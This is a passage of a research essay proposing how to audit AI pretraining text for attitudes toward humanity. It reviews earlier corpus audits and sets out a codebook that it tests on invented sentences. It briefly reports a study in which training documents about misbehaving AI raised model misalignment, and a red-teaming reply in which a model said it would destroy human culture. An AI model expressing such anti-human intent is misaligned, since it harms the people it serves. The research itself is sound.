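# How to measure what AI training text says about humanity as a whole

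## What audits of training text have measured so far

A large language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next word of existing text. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus. The corpus contains hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from public web pages, with books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and computer code mixed in. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers add that behaviour in post-training, a much smaller second stage that uses example conversations and people's preferences between answers.

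Much of the web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes monthly snapshots of large parts of the public web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how one well-known corpus, C4, was made from the April 2019 snapshot. Its makers dropped lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words. They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing any word from a public list of obscenities. They kept only pages that a language detector judged to be English with a probability of at least 0.99. Of 1.1 billion English pages, 365 million remained, containing about 156 billion tokens. An audit of C4 therefore measures only the text that passed these filters. The obscenity list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model assigned to African American English, compared with 6.2% of those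 it assigned to white-aligned English.

Most commercial developers keep their corpora private, so outsiders work with a handful of open ones. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo models on Dolma. The Falcon models were trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, and the Pythia models on the Pile, an older and more mixed collection. FineWeb, a large web corpus, was released in 2024.

Training text contains a great deal of complaint about the human race and a great deal of affection for it, and people disagree about which would affect a model more. The balance may matter, because some evidence from a related subject suggests that later training does not erase the effects of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters, in which the researchers varied the share of synthetic documents that show an AI system behaving well or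 badly and held the rest constant. More documents about misbehaving AI produced more misbehaviour, while more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The researchers' keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data as text that mentions AI. The experiment did not test whether writing about humans similarly affects how a model treats humans, which is hard to study before someone knows how much such writing there is and whether it is mostly favourable or unfavourable.

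### Harmful text and hostile text

Audits of training text have mostly looked for material that a developer would want to remove. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4 Omni to classify one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The model rated each page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. A topical page discusses harmful matter without promoting it, as a history of riots does, while a toxic page promotes it. The toxic share was 4.1% in Common Crawl, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb.

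Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand to check the model. Of the pages the model flagged as toxic, 87% were toxic by the experts' labels, and it flagged 79% of all the toxic pages. For hate and violence it flagged only 61%, which the team attributes to pages that merely report someone's hateful statement. Toxic pages in that category made up 0.2% to 0.3% of each corpus.

These percentages don't measure attitudes to humanity. Over half of Common Crawl's toxic share is sexual material, which need not express any view of the species, and a polite essay in favour of human extinction could be classed as safe or topical. The same objection applies to the "data safety report card" that *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes for corpora. The card gives the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases per million tokens, by category of harm.

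A second line of work examines how text describes particular groups, which comes closer to measuring an attitude. Dodge and colleagues started with a crude method, counting the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention an ethnicity. They found that 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points shrank to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles, so the corpus-wide figure is an average over sources that differ considerably. It also doesn't measure a view of humanity, because it compares two groups by the words that happen to appear near their names.

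Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, improved on analyzing nearby words by using two classifiers. They started with more than three million English documents from Common Crawl and 97 keywords in ten classes, such as race, nationality and disability. They used a small classifier to keep only keywords that refer to people, such as "Asian" in "Asian visitors" but not in "Asian cuisine". A second classifier then labeled each sentence as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the people named. Among the race and ethnicity keywords, "white" had the largest share of sentences labeled negative, above 20%.

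Regard in that figure means how people appear in a sentence, which may differ from what the writer thinks of their group. In one of the team's examples, a sentence in which three white males assault a man and make racist comments counts as negative regard for "white". It is a crime report about three individuals, and its author may hold no opinion of white people as a group.

The team also scored how strongly a word w goes with a group a:

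score(w, a) = p(w | a) / average of p(w | a′) over all groups a′ in the same class

Here p(w | a) is the probability that w occurs in a sentence that mentions a. A high score for "supremacist" and "white" means that "supremacist" appears more often with "white" than with the other racial and ethnic groups. This score has no obvious counterpart for humanity as a whole, because there are no comparison groups to average over unless an auditor chooses some, such as animals or machines.

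Adding up the regard figures for "white" and the other groups would not measure an attitude to humanity, even though the groups together cover a good part of it. A writer who criticizes one nation is often praising another, and the sum would count both without reflecting what the writer meant by either. It would also leave out sentences such as "humans are selfish", which contain none of the 97 keywords.

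The largest collection of this sort lies outside pretraining corpora. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) describes 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 that bear on six social distinctions: race, sexuality, age, ability, body weight and skin tone. Human coders judged less than 10% of the sampled posts irrelevant. Each post has labels for sentiment, emotion, moral language and generalisation. The generalisation label separates a remark about one's gay neighbour from a claim about gay people. Any study of humanity needs a similar distinction, so that it counts "people are greedy" but not "my boss is greedy". Automatic sentiment labels varied widely by tool, with three tools rating between 20% and 64% of the same posts negative. Even if the tools agreed, their results would only describe talk about six social distinctions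 on one website, because the filter was not designed to find posts about people in general.

Dehumanising language means almost the opposite of contempt for humanity, although the two may look closely related. Calling a person vermin denies him a rank that the insult presupposes is worth having. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, collected 565,304 paragraphs from film subtitles and from political forums in Common Crawl, choosing those that contained names of groups, animal metaphors or words of moral disgust. Two annotators labelled a further 918 samples by hand. A classifier trained on most of these labels flagged 8.03% of the large collection. On labelled data, about a third of its flags were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the true cases. The 8.03% is also not a rate for web text at large, because the team had already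 selected the paragraphs for suspicious words.

Other studies measure tone without regard to its target. *Positivity of the English language* (2011) used online workers' ratings of how happy individual words are, with "laughter" at 8.50, "terrorist" at 1.30 and "the" near the neutral point of 5. It found a bias toward positive words in four large bodies of text, drawn from literature, news, songs and social media. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) reports something similar for pretraining corpora, where joy was the most common emotion and anger was rare. These results don't show how writers see humanity, since a cheerful hotel review expresses no opinion of it and a sad novel may express great tenderness toward it.

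*Social Priors* (2026) trained models on synthetic texts about how people treat one another. Any effect could have come from beliefs about human conduct or only from the tone of the texts. To separate the two, the study added two sets of model-written documents about good and bad luck, in which nobody's behaviour causes anything. The first batch of good-luck stories scored almost neutral in tone (+0.10) because most of them dwelt on the danger before the rescue. A tone score can therefore miss whether a short story ends well, which makes it a poor measure of a text's view of humanity.

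### An audit with a target and a direction

These counts don't capture stance, which is a text's support, opposition or neutrality toward a named target, as distinct from its general mood. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured stance across whole pretraining corpora. Theirs is the closest published design for measuring what training text says about humanity as a whole. They studied how much text leans left or right and where it stands on eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection.

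The study sampled four pretraining corpora: Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 (a smaller, more selective corpus used to continue training the same model), RefinedWeb, and a deduplicated version of the Pile. The largest is about four terabytes, far too much to classify in full, so the study used reservoir sampling to draw random samples. In this method, a program reads through the corpus once and keeps the first N documents. It then admits each later document, number i in the sequence, with probability N/i, and each admitted document replaces a randomly chosen one in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection without requiring the total number of documents in advance.

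The team set N at 500,000 for Dolma 3 and at 200,000 for each of the others. It left out subsets of code and mathematics, and kept only documents that a language classifier scored above 0.7 for English. It sampled documents uniformly, so a short product page counts as much as a book.

Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the document received the non-neutral label. If one chose left and the other chose right, it received Gemma's label. "Neutral" covered both non-political text and politically centrist text.

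| Corpus | Size | Documents classified | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 4.05 TB | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 180 GB | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 1.68 TB | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 451 GB | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

On average, about 5.4% of the documents were politically engaged, meaning they leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four corpora. Two post-training datasets for the Olmo 3 model had a smaller share of politically engaged documents, about 2.5%, but leaned further left, with left-to-right ratios of 4.46 and 6.28.

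Sampling error in the ratios is small. For Dolma 3, the 95% interval runs from 1.73 to 1.82. Classifier error is a larger concern. On 2,923 news articles labeled by humans, the pair of models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted the left. False positives could have the opposite effect or inflate both counts. Neutral documents outnumber the rest by about seventeen to one, so even a low error rate among them would add many false positives.

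The team ran one check based on who published each document. In RefinedWeb, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning news outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones, and the two Dolma corpora skewed the same way. But the check covers only news, and 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were classified as left-leaning, so it is better evidence for the direction of the skew than for its size.

To test a classifier on the eight policy issues, the team needed gold labels, which are human labels treated as correct. Two annotators, a master's student and one of the paper's authors, read 200 documents from Dolma and marked each as supporting, opposing or neutral on every issue. The student's share took 22 hours. When the two disagreed, the one with more experience in political science decided.

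The study reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement two people would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the share of documents on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

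The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. On one of the eight issues, the final labels were 21 supporting, 8 opposing and 171 neutral. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would still agree on about 74% of the documents. If the real annotators had agreed on 90%, for example, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744), or about 0.61. The actual kappa values ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection, with an average of about 0.65. This is respectable for a matter of judgement, but careful readers with written guidelines still often differed over what position a web page takes. There is no reason to expect them to differ less over what a page says about humanity than over its position on tax and spending.

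The 200 annotated documents were chosen by topic, which limits what they can show. The team turned documents and sample policy statements into numerical vectors, kept the documents that lay close to the statements for some issue, and drew the 200 from those. This was sensible, because a random sample of 200 would have included about eleven political documents. Even so, between 132 and 174 of the 200 were neutral on any given issue, and only eight expressed opposition on one issue. GPT-5.4 mini, the model that then labelled stance across the corpora, did fairly well on this set. On average, 78% of the positions it reported were right, and it found 84% of those that were there. But the set cannot show how often the model would report a position in an ordinary page, such as one about plumbing.

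With the labels in hand, the team reduced each issue to one number, the net stance:

net stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

A policy's score is the number of documents that support it minus the number that oppose it, divided by the sum of the two. The score ranges from −1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to +1, when every one supports it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives +0.59. For "law and order", 705 documents were in support and 919 were opposed, which gives −0.13.

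The formula excludes documents that take no position. The environmental score is based on 1,056 documents, about half a percent of the RefinedWeb sample. A strong net stance can therefore come from a very small share of the text, and the score alone doesn't show this. An audit of attitudes to humanity that used this formula would also have to publish the share of documents that take any stance.

The four corpora agreed closely across the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96, although different teams had filtered them in different ways. Ceron and colleagues infer that filtering changes the strength of a stance on some issues but not its direction. They also compared the corpora with the answers of models trained on them.

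The design would need changes to measure what text says about humanity. Political documents tend to be recognisable by their vocabulary, so a first pass that discards about 95% of the text as neutral loses little political content. But remarks on human nature turn up in novels, sermons, forum arguments and obituaries. The team sorted 30,000 of its neutral documents by topic, including some from post-training data. The largest cluster, with 4,436 documents, was casual conversation, and others contained fictional scenes and family drama. A political audit may well discard much of what people write about people.

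### The missing count

A search on 4 December 2026 found no audit of stance toward humanity in a pretraining corpus. It used four queries, three on the preprint server arXiv and one on the open web, with the wordings "misanthropy", "anti-human", "human nature" and "attitudes toward humanity". It did not try "humankind". With so few queries, the search could have missed a study that uses other terms, so it supports only the claim that no such audit is easy to find.

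The closest studies usually measure the output of models, and none measures what training text says about humanity. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to question another and listed some of the replies as anti-human sentiment. In one reply, the model wrote that it would blow up human culture for the sake of world peace. These replies don't show how common such sentences were in the training text, or whether the model picked up the idea from science fiction, pamphlets or jokes. Another study looks at what AI agents post about humans, which is also model output. *Social Priors* covers a similar subject, but its texts about human conduct were made for the experiment, so they don't show the proportion of such texts in a real corpus.

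Questioning a finished model may be an unreliable way to measure what its pretraining text says about the world, because post-training can change the answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' scores with those of 5,171 adults on a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales. But the base version of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored within the human range on three scales and just below it on the fourth. The post-trained version scored significantly lower than the base version on "good", "safe" and "alive". Much of that model's negative view of the world therefore arose after pretraining, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to the pretraining corpus.

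## What counts as an attitude toward humanity

Before counting sentences that express an attitude toward humanity, researchers have to decide which ones qualify. *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2021) quotes Jonathan Swift, who hated "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. A tally of warm and cold words would give this remark a middling score because it contains both. A reader can judge it better by identifying the target (whom the hatred is about), the attitude (what sort it is) and the holder (Swift himself or someone else).

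There seems to be no published codebook (annotators' written rules for assigning labels) for attitudes toward humanity, so the definitions below are a proposal. They are based on philosophers' writing about misanthropy, a 1960s questionnaire on human nature, and a study of how one newspaper wrote about gay people.

### Whom the attitude is about

An attitude toward humanity is an attitude toward human beings in general, rather than toward particular people or groups. *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (Svoboda, 2022) makes the same distinction. On Svoboda's account, misogynists and racists are not misanthropes, because their ill will is directed only at a group. Someone who dislikes certain acquaintances for their irritating habits is not a misanthrope either, since otherwise nearly everyone would be one.

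Svoboda offers a test for whether a dislike is aimed at people in general. Suppose a man dislikes humans because he finds them too proud, and then learns that he has misjudged one of them, who is modest. He stops disliking that person. If he still dislikes people in general, then they were the target of his dislike. An annotator can similarly ask whether the writer of a passage would have to take the claim back if one person turned out to be different.

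"Humans are selfish" is a generic statement, a sentence about a kind that tolerates exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although drakes and ducklings lay none, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although only a small share of them do. No fixed proportion makes a generic true, so a reader can't translate it into "all" or even "most". One generous person is enough to refute "all humans are selfish" but not "humans are selfish", so someone can sincerely believe the generic while making an exception for their mother. Svoboda, who does not claim to be an exception himself, holds that humanity in general is morally bad but grants that there are exceptional individuals.

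An annotator should label "humans are selfish" as a claim about humanity, without asking whether the author believes it of everyone. The label stands even if the next sentence praises a friend. Sentences with quantities need more care. "Most people would cheat if they could" should be counted because it generalises about human beings, but "forty per cent of drivers have sent a text at the wheel" should not, because it reports a finding about drivers.

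A long passage about wrongdoing need not be about humanity as a whole. Kidd uses the term "confinement strategies" for the usual replies to a misanthrope, in which the critic accepts that the horrors happened but attributes them to unusually awful people or to unusual conditions such as a civil war. To resist this, the misanthrope has to show that human failings are ubiquitous and entrenched, terms Kidd takes from the philosopher David E. Cooper (*Animals and Misanthropy*, 2018). Ubiquitous failings occur almost everywhere in human life, and entrenched ones are so much a part of its ordinary arrangements that a little moral effort would not remove them. Annotators can look for the same two claims. A historian who traces a massacre to one militia is confining the blame, but calling the massacre typical of what people do when nobody stops them would be a judgment about humanity.

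Nouns and pronouns are a limited guide to whether a statement is about humanity. "Mankind", "the human race" and "our species" nearly always refer to humanity as a whole. "People" often doesn't. In "people say the new bridge is ugly" it means some of the residents, and in "people waited two hours" it means those in the queue. "We" is the hardest to interpret, because it can mean a firm, a family, a nation or the species, and writers switch between these within a paragraph. In "we ship worldwide" it means a shop. In "we have emptied the seas" it probably means humanity, though in a fishing company's newsletter it would mean the company.

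A workable rule is for the annotator to replace a word such as "we" with "human beings in general" and check whether the meaning survives. It roughly survives in "human beings in general have emptied the seas" but not in "human beings in general say the new bridge is ugly". If the surrounding paragraph doesn't make clear who "we" are, the annotator uses the label "target unclear".

Complaints about "people these days" can target either humanity or a group. *Misanthropy and the Hatred of Humanity* (2020) takes from the political theorist Judith Shklar the example of Shakespeare's Timon of Athens, who hated only his contemporaries and his immediate world. Other misanthropes compare the whole species as it is now with a better past, such as the Garden of Eden, or with a better future. When a writer compares humanity today with humanity at another time, the annotator should record humanity as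 the target and note the period. When the writer compares the young with the old, or a town now with the same town in 1970, the target is a group.

Human nature needs a label of its own, because a writer can think well of what people are by nature and badly of what they have become. Rousseau, for example, thought natural man peaceable and civilised man corrupt. Kidd defines misanthropy as condemnation of the moral character of humankind "as it has come to be", and deliberately leaves out human nature. The historian Rutger Bregman argues in *Humankind* that most people are pretty decent deep down, and Kidd answers that this is irrelevant to whether modern life is full of cruelty and greed. Other writers locate the fault in our nature. Kant's "radical evil", as Svoboda explains it, is a natural tendency to put one's own interest before the moral law, although Kant thought everyone remains free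 to resist it.

Most generic sentences don't make clear whether the writer means humankind as it is or human nature. The simplest convention is to assume the first, and to use the human-nature label only where the writer mentions instinct, birth, original sin or what people are "deep down".

Kidd (2023) argues in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* that social practices and institutions can corrupt people by encouraging their failings. But an author who blames an institution may well be defending humanity. For example, one objection Svoboda answers is that the fault lies with capitalism, not with human beings. An attack on banks, churches or governments is therefore evidence of an attitude toward humanity only if its author also draws a conclusion about people in general.

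### Which attitude it is

Svoboda finds four attitudes under the word "misanthropy", which the dictionary defines as hatred of mankind. An annotator therefore needs to ask more than whether a text is hateful. Dislike is a distaste for people. Hatred, as he uses the term, means wishing them ill. Contempt is the belief that others are of little value compared with oneself, so it always exempts the person who feels it. The fourth is the judgement that humanity is morally bad, which requires no ill feeling. Someone who makes that judgement can include himself in it, and can like other people, respect them and wish them well.

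Svoboda defends only the judgement. He supports it partly with a long list of wrongs, from war and slavery to mass extinction, and partly with the Asymmetry Thesis, his term for the claim that a bad deed counts for more than a good one even when the harm and the benefit are equal. He points out that we condemn a philanthropist who saved hundreds of lives but also committed a few murders. Whether or not he is right about humanity, his example shows that a writer can credit human beings with many good deeds and still condemn them, so annotators can't determine a passage's verdict by counting the good and bad things in it.

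Kidd, like Cooper, treats misanthropy as a verdict on humanity, and he describes four types of misanthrope by how they live with it. All four condemn humanity, but only the first has to wish it harm. The Enemy of Mankind wants to harm people, or at least welcomes harm to them. The Fugitive withdraws from human company. The Activist attempts large-scale moral reform, as Confucius did by teaching, reviving rituals and looking for rulers who would take his advice. The Quietist, modeled on the Daoist Zhuangzi, stays in the world but keeps his desires simple and avoids its ambitions.

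Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes* notes that some writers still define misanthropy as hatred of humanity. The literary scholar Andrew Gibson holds that misanthropy is impossible, because a misanthrope is human and would have to hate himself. Kidd reasonably replies that self-hatred is common. An audit doesn't have to settle this dispute as long as it records verdicts and hatred separately. The proposal here is to label five attitudes separately.

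| Attitude | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdict | Human beings are on the whole good | Human beings are on the whole bad |
| Feeling | Affection, admiration | Dislike, disgust, contempt |
| Trust | One can rely on people | People will cheat or let one down |
| Welfare | The holder wants people to fare well | The holder wants them to suffer, or is glad when they do |
| Continuation | Humanity should go on | Humanity should come to an end |

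In everyday use, "hatred" covers both strong dislike and ill will, so a hateful passage will often be unfavourable on both feeling and welfare. But an attitude can be unfavourable on one and favourable on the other. Svoboda borrows Kant's example of a cold-hearted benefactor, who doesn't care for people but reliably does right by them. His attitude would be unfavourable on feeling, but favourable on welfare if he acts from real concern and not only from duty.

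Trust has the longest history of measurement. In 1964 the psychologist Lawrence Wrightsman published the Philosophies of Human Nature scale, a questionnaire that researchers have since adapted for language models. As UBC Sauder's *Philosophy of Human Nature* explains, it measures what a person expects of people's behaviour, using 84 items with six-point ratings. There are fourteen items for each of six dimensions:

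- Trustworthiness: how far people are moral, honest and reliable.
- Altruism: how far they are unselfish and concerned for others.
- Independence: how well they keep to their convictions under pressure to conform.
- Strength of will and rationality: how well they understand their own motives and control what happens to them.
- Complexity: how hard they are to understand.
- Variability: how much they differ from one another and can change.

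Anderson (1969) describes the scoring in *Philosophy of Human Nature as a Function of Political Preference*. Each dimension runs from −42 to +42. The first four add up to a score for the "favorableness" of human nature, from −168 to +168. Complexity and variability add up to a separate "multiplexity" score.

The separate score for complexity and variability makes sense because neither has a good or bad end. "People are a mystery" is neither praise nor blame, so an annotator should mark it neutral. Remarks about honesty and reliability belong under trust. Selfishness is a moral fault, so "people only look after themselves" fits better under moral verdict. Independence and strength of will don't fit the table well. Someone who thinks people are weak-willed may pity them for it, so it is safest to leave such remarks unlabelled unless the writer adds a judgement. None of the six dimensions covers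 welfare or continuation, and someone with a low opinion of people can still care about their welfare. A prison governor, for example, might expect the worst of people and spend her career trying to improve their lives.

Anderson's results also show how adding different attitudes together can mislead. He gave the scale to 120 Republicans and Democrats, half of them students, in a county of Washington State. One group consisted of fifteen Democratic students who took little part in politics. Without the constant that Anderson added to every score, they averaged −10.8 on altruism and +12.7 on strength of will. They appear to have thought people rather selfish and rather strong-willed, but their total for favourableness was about −0.5, almost exactly the middle of the range, which makes them look as if they had no opinion.

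A single label can hide different attitudes in text in the same way. In an invented set of a hundred passages about humanity, sixty authors condemn it, twenty praise it and twenty give no verdict. The formula that Ceron and colleagues used for political issues gives a net stance on moral verdict of (20 − 60) / 80, or −0.5. In the same passages, forty-five authors want people to fare well, five wish them ill and fifty don't say, which gives a net stance on welfare of +0.8. An audit with a single label would report some number between the two, depending on which attitude its annotators noticed first.

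Such combinations are easy to find in published writing. *Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018) replies to the philosopher Todd May, who had asked in the *New York Times* whether human extinction would be a tragedy. The essay expresses a liking for human beings, accuses human civilisation of "seemingly endless pointless atrocities", and says humanity could do well if it changed its ways. It is unfavourable, or close to it, on moral verdict, but favourable on feeling and continuation.

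May has since written a book on the question, *Should We Go Extinct?*, which Daily Philosophy reviews in *Better for Us if You Leave Now*. He describes in detail what people do to chickens and pigs in factory farms. He also argues that the world would be poorer if nobody were left to experience beauty, find truth or lead a good life, and he urges readers to make things better. He concludes that if our species can't learn to live in a more morally sensitive way, the world might be better off without it. A fair annotator would mark the book unfavourable on verdict, favourable on welfare and mixed on continuation. "Mixed" means that one holder takes both sides of the same attitude.

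Continuation is the attitude readers are most likely to confuse with the others, because a wish for human extinction can come from opposite motives. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* discusses environmentalists who look forward to our disappearance, a position Adam Kirsch calls "Anthropocene antihumanism". The philosopher David Benatar wants people to voluntarily stop having children until the population declines to zero. He argues partly from the harm people do to others and partly from concern for people themselves, whose lives he thinks go badly. Svoboda believes the disappearance of humanity would improve the world, yet he rejects hatred and any desire to harm people. All three positions are unfavourable on continuation, but the label for welfare has to come from the rest of the text. A forecast of extinction is not enough to show an unfavourable attitude toward continuation,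 because an author can expect extinction without wanting it.

*Misanthropy and the Hatred of Humanity* quotes Cooper's distinction between pessimism and misanthropy, which helps in classifying gloomy writing. Pessimists dwell on the suffering, frustration and absurdity that stand in the way of happiness, while misanthropes dwell on failings for which humankind is accountable. A writer who says "Life is mostly pain" is expressing pessimism without judging human beings, and often feels sorry for them.

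Scores for individual words can't capture any of these distinctions. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) uses a list of 20,000 words rated for pleasantness from 0 to 1. "Human" is rated 0.767, well above the neutral point of 0.5, and "person" is rated 0.646. Someone who condemns the human race will name it repeatedly, and each mention would raise the passage's score. The team removed words such as "gay" and "lesbian" from the list before scoring paragraphs about gay people, because the low ratings of those words would have distorted the result. An auditor of attitudes toward humanity would have to remove "human" because its high rating would make hostile passages seem more favorable.

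### Silence and indifference

The table has no row for indifference because it is hard to identify from text, although an indifferent system could do people a great deal of harm without any ill will. For example, "Tighten the valve a quarter turn and check for leaks" contains nothing about humanity. Its author may love humanity, despise it or never have thought about it, and the instructions would read the same.

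If an auditor counts silence about humanity as indifference, the result measures how much of the corpus is about other subjects. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which six are favourable to humanity, four are unfavourable and 990 don't mention it. The auditor would call the corpus 99% indifferent. Adding 1,000 plumbing manuals would raise that figure to 99.5%, even though the manuals express no attitude toward humanity.

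A stance audit should distinguish three cases. Some text doesn't mention humanity. Some mentions it without evaluating it, as in "humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes". Occasionally, a writer expresses indifference, for example by saying that he doesn't care what becomes of the species. Only the third case expresses an attitude, so the audit can count only that case as indifference. It will probably be rare, since people who don't care about a subject seldom write about it.

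Accusations of indifference and advice to withdraw from grand causes can both be mistaken for avowed indifference. Svoboda, who accuses humanity of indifference to the ecological damage it does, is plainly not indifferent himself. Cooper recommends a quiet life to misanthropes, but insists that this is not "shoulder-shrugging indifference" and that it leaves room for relieving suffering close to home.

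A fair objection is that some silences do reveal something. If an engineer's report on a burst dam lists the lost cattle and machinery but leaves out the drowned villagers, most readers would find the omission chilling, because they know what such a report should contain. To measure such omissions, a researcher would have to choose a type of document, establish what it normally mentions, and look for departures. That would be worth doing for accident reports or military histories, but it would be a separate study with its own sample. A stance audit that finds little avowed indifference therefore does not establish that the corpus shows much care for people.

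### Whose attitude it is

In Molière's play *The Misanthrope*, Alceste announces that he hates all men. His friend Philinte agrees that humanity is a disgrace but stays calm and keeps his friends. Their views are not necessarily Molière's. Kidd quotes Alceste's lines in an article to illustrate the definition of misanthropy as hatred, which he rejects. If a web crawl collected both documents, an audit that ignored who holds each attitude would record two outbursts of hatred, although one document is a comedy and the other is a scholarly argument.

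The holder of an attitude can be the author, a person the author quotes, a narrator or a character. Mendelsohn and colleagues studied 93,977 paragraphs about gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015. They considered whether to measure the view of the individual reporter, the newspaper as an institution or society at large, and chose the newspaper. So they kept quotations, paraphrases and opinion articles along with the reporters' own words, reasoning that a newspaper frames an issue partly by choosing whom to quote.

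This decision concerned how to interpret the figures, and the team did not label each passage by its speaker. The team acknowledges that its methods can't separate a journalist's view from the views the journalist reports. One of the lowest-scoring paragraphs quotes a speaker who calls for killing gay people, among many others. The score correctly reflects the speaker's attitude, but it can't be used to infer what the reporter thought of him.

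Negation and sarcasm caused further errors. One article reported a judge's finding that opponents of gay marriage could not prove it harmed them. The software extracted "gay marriage harmed them" and recorded a strongly negative view of gay marriage. Another writer mocked a candidate for Congress for claiming that admitting gay soldiers could strengthen Al Qaeda. Because "strengthen" is a positive verb, the software recorded a favourable view of gay people (+0.70).

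Training text raises a question that doesn't arise for a newspaper, namely whether the holder matters to the model at all. In the standard form of pretraining, the model adjusts itself to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave it after reading all the tokens before it. The sum weights every position equally, so a villain's quoted speech of 200 tokens adds as many terms as a sermon of 200 tokens. If the purpose is to describe what the model has to learn to write, the measure should therefore count all voices together. The reasoning of Mendelsohn and colleagues about quotations also applies in part, since an author who gives a character ten pages of eloquent contempt has chosen to do so.

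One reason to keep voices separate is that the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, which often show who is speaking. It can therefore learn that contempt for humanity is likely after "the warlord sneered" and unlikely in a letter from a nurse. A thousand such villains might mainly teach it that villains despise people, which is nearly the opposite of what a pooled count would suggest. A base model can write in the voice of many personas (characters or types of speaker), and the assistant that developers later train it to be is one of them. What the model learned from warlords may or may not affect how it writes as the assistant.

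Recording each attitude separately is better than pooling them, because an analyst can combine separate records later but can't split a pooled figure. It does give annotators more work and more chances to make errors. For each attitude, they would record who holds it and whether the author endorses it, rejects it or leaves the matter open. The default holder is the narrator or a character in fiction, even when the story is in the first person, and the author in an essay or forum post, even one written under a pseudonym. For irony, the annotator should label what the writer means and flag that the literal wording suggests the opposite, since a classifier will probably misread the passage.

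### Ten test sentences

The invented sentences below are labeled according to these definitions. If an item doesn't list one of the five attitudes, the sentence doesn't express that attitude. Two careful readers would probably disagree about some of the labels, especially the one for number 8, and only a trial with real annotators could show how often.

1. "Humans are selfish." The target is humankind, the holder is the author, and the moral verdict is unfavourable. As a generic statement it allows for generous people. It gives no sign that the author dislikes humans, wishes them ill or wants them gone.

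2. "People these days would step over a dying man to get a better photograph." This is an unfavourable verdict by the author on humankind, with a note that it concerns the present. The exaggeration doesn't matter, because nobody would read it as a statistic. If the next sentence blamed teenagers, the target would change to a group and the sentence would drop out of the count.

3. "People are born kind, and the market teaches them greed." The author's verdict is favourable on human nature and unfavourable on humankind as it is. The attack on the market concerns an institution, so it doesn't count. An annotator who had only one label for "humanity" would have to throw half of this sentence away.

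4. "We knew what the smoke would do to our grandchildren, and we went on burning." In a lament about the climate, "we" passes the substitution test and means humankind, although in the memoir of a coal company's director it would not. The author's verdict is unfavourable. Welfare is favourable, because the whole complaint rests on the harm to the grandchildren. Sorrow is not dislike, so feeling stays blank.

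5. "Every human life holds more pain than joy, so the kind thing is for all of us to stop having children." This antinatalist argument is unfavourable on continuation, since humanity would end if everyone followed the advice. It is favourable on welfare, because the author wants to spare people pain. There is no moral verdict, as the author blames nobody. "I have decided not to have children" would get no label at all.

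6. "'Your species is a rash,' said the Admiral, 'and I have brought the ointment.'" The holder is a character, who is unfavourable on feeling, welfare and continuation. One line isn't enough to show what the author thinks of him, so endorsement is "open". In most adventure stories the rest of the plot would change that to "rejects".

7. "The pamphlet calls mankind a plague, but plagues do not run into burning houses to fetch other people's children." It takes two records to label this. The pamphlet's writer, whom the author quotes and rejects, is unfavourable on feeling. The author gives a favourable moral verdict, which is a generic claim too, since very few people have ever run into a burning house.

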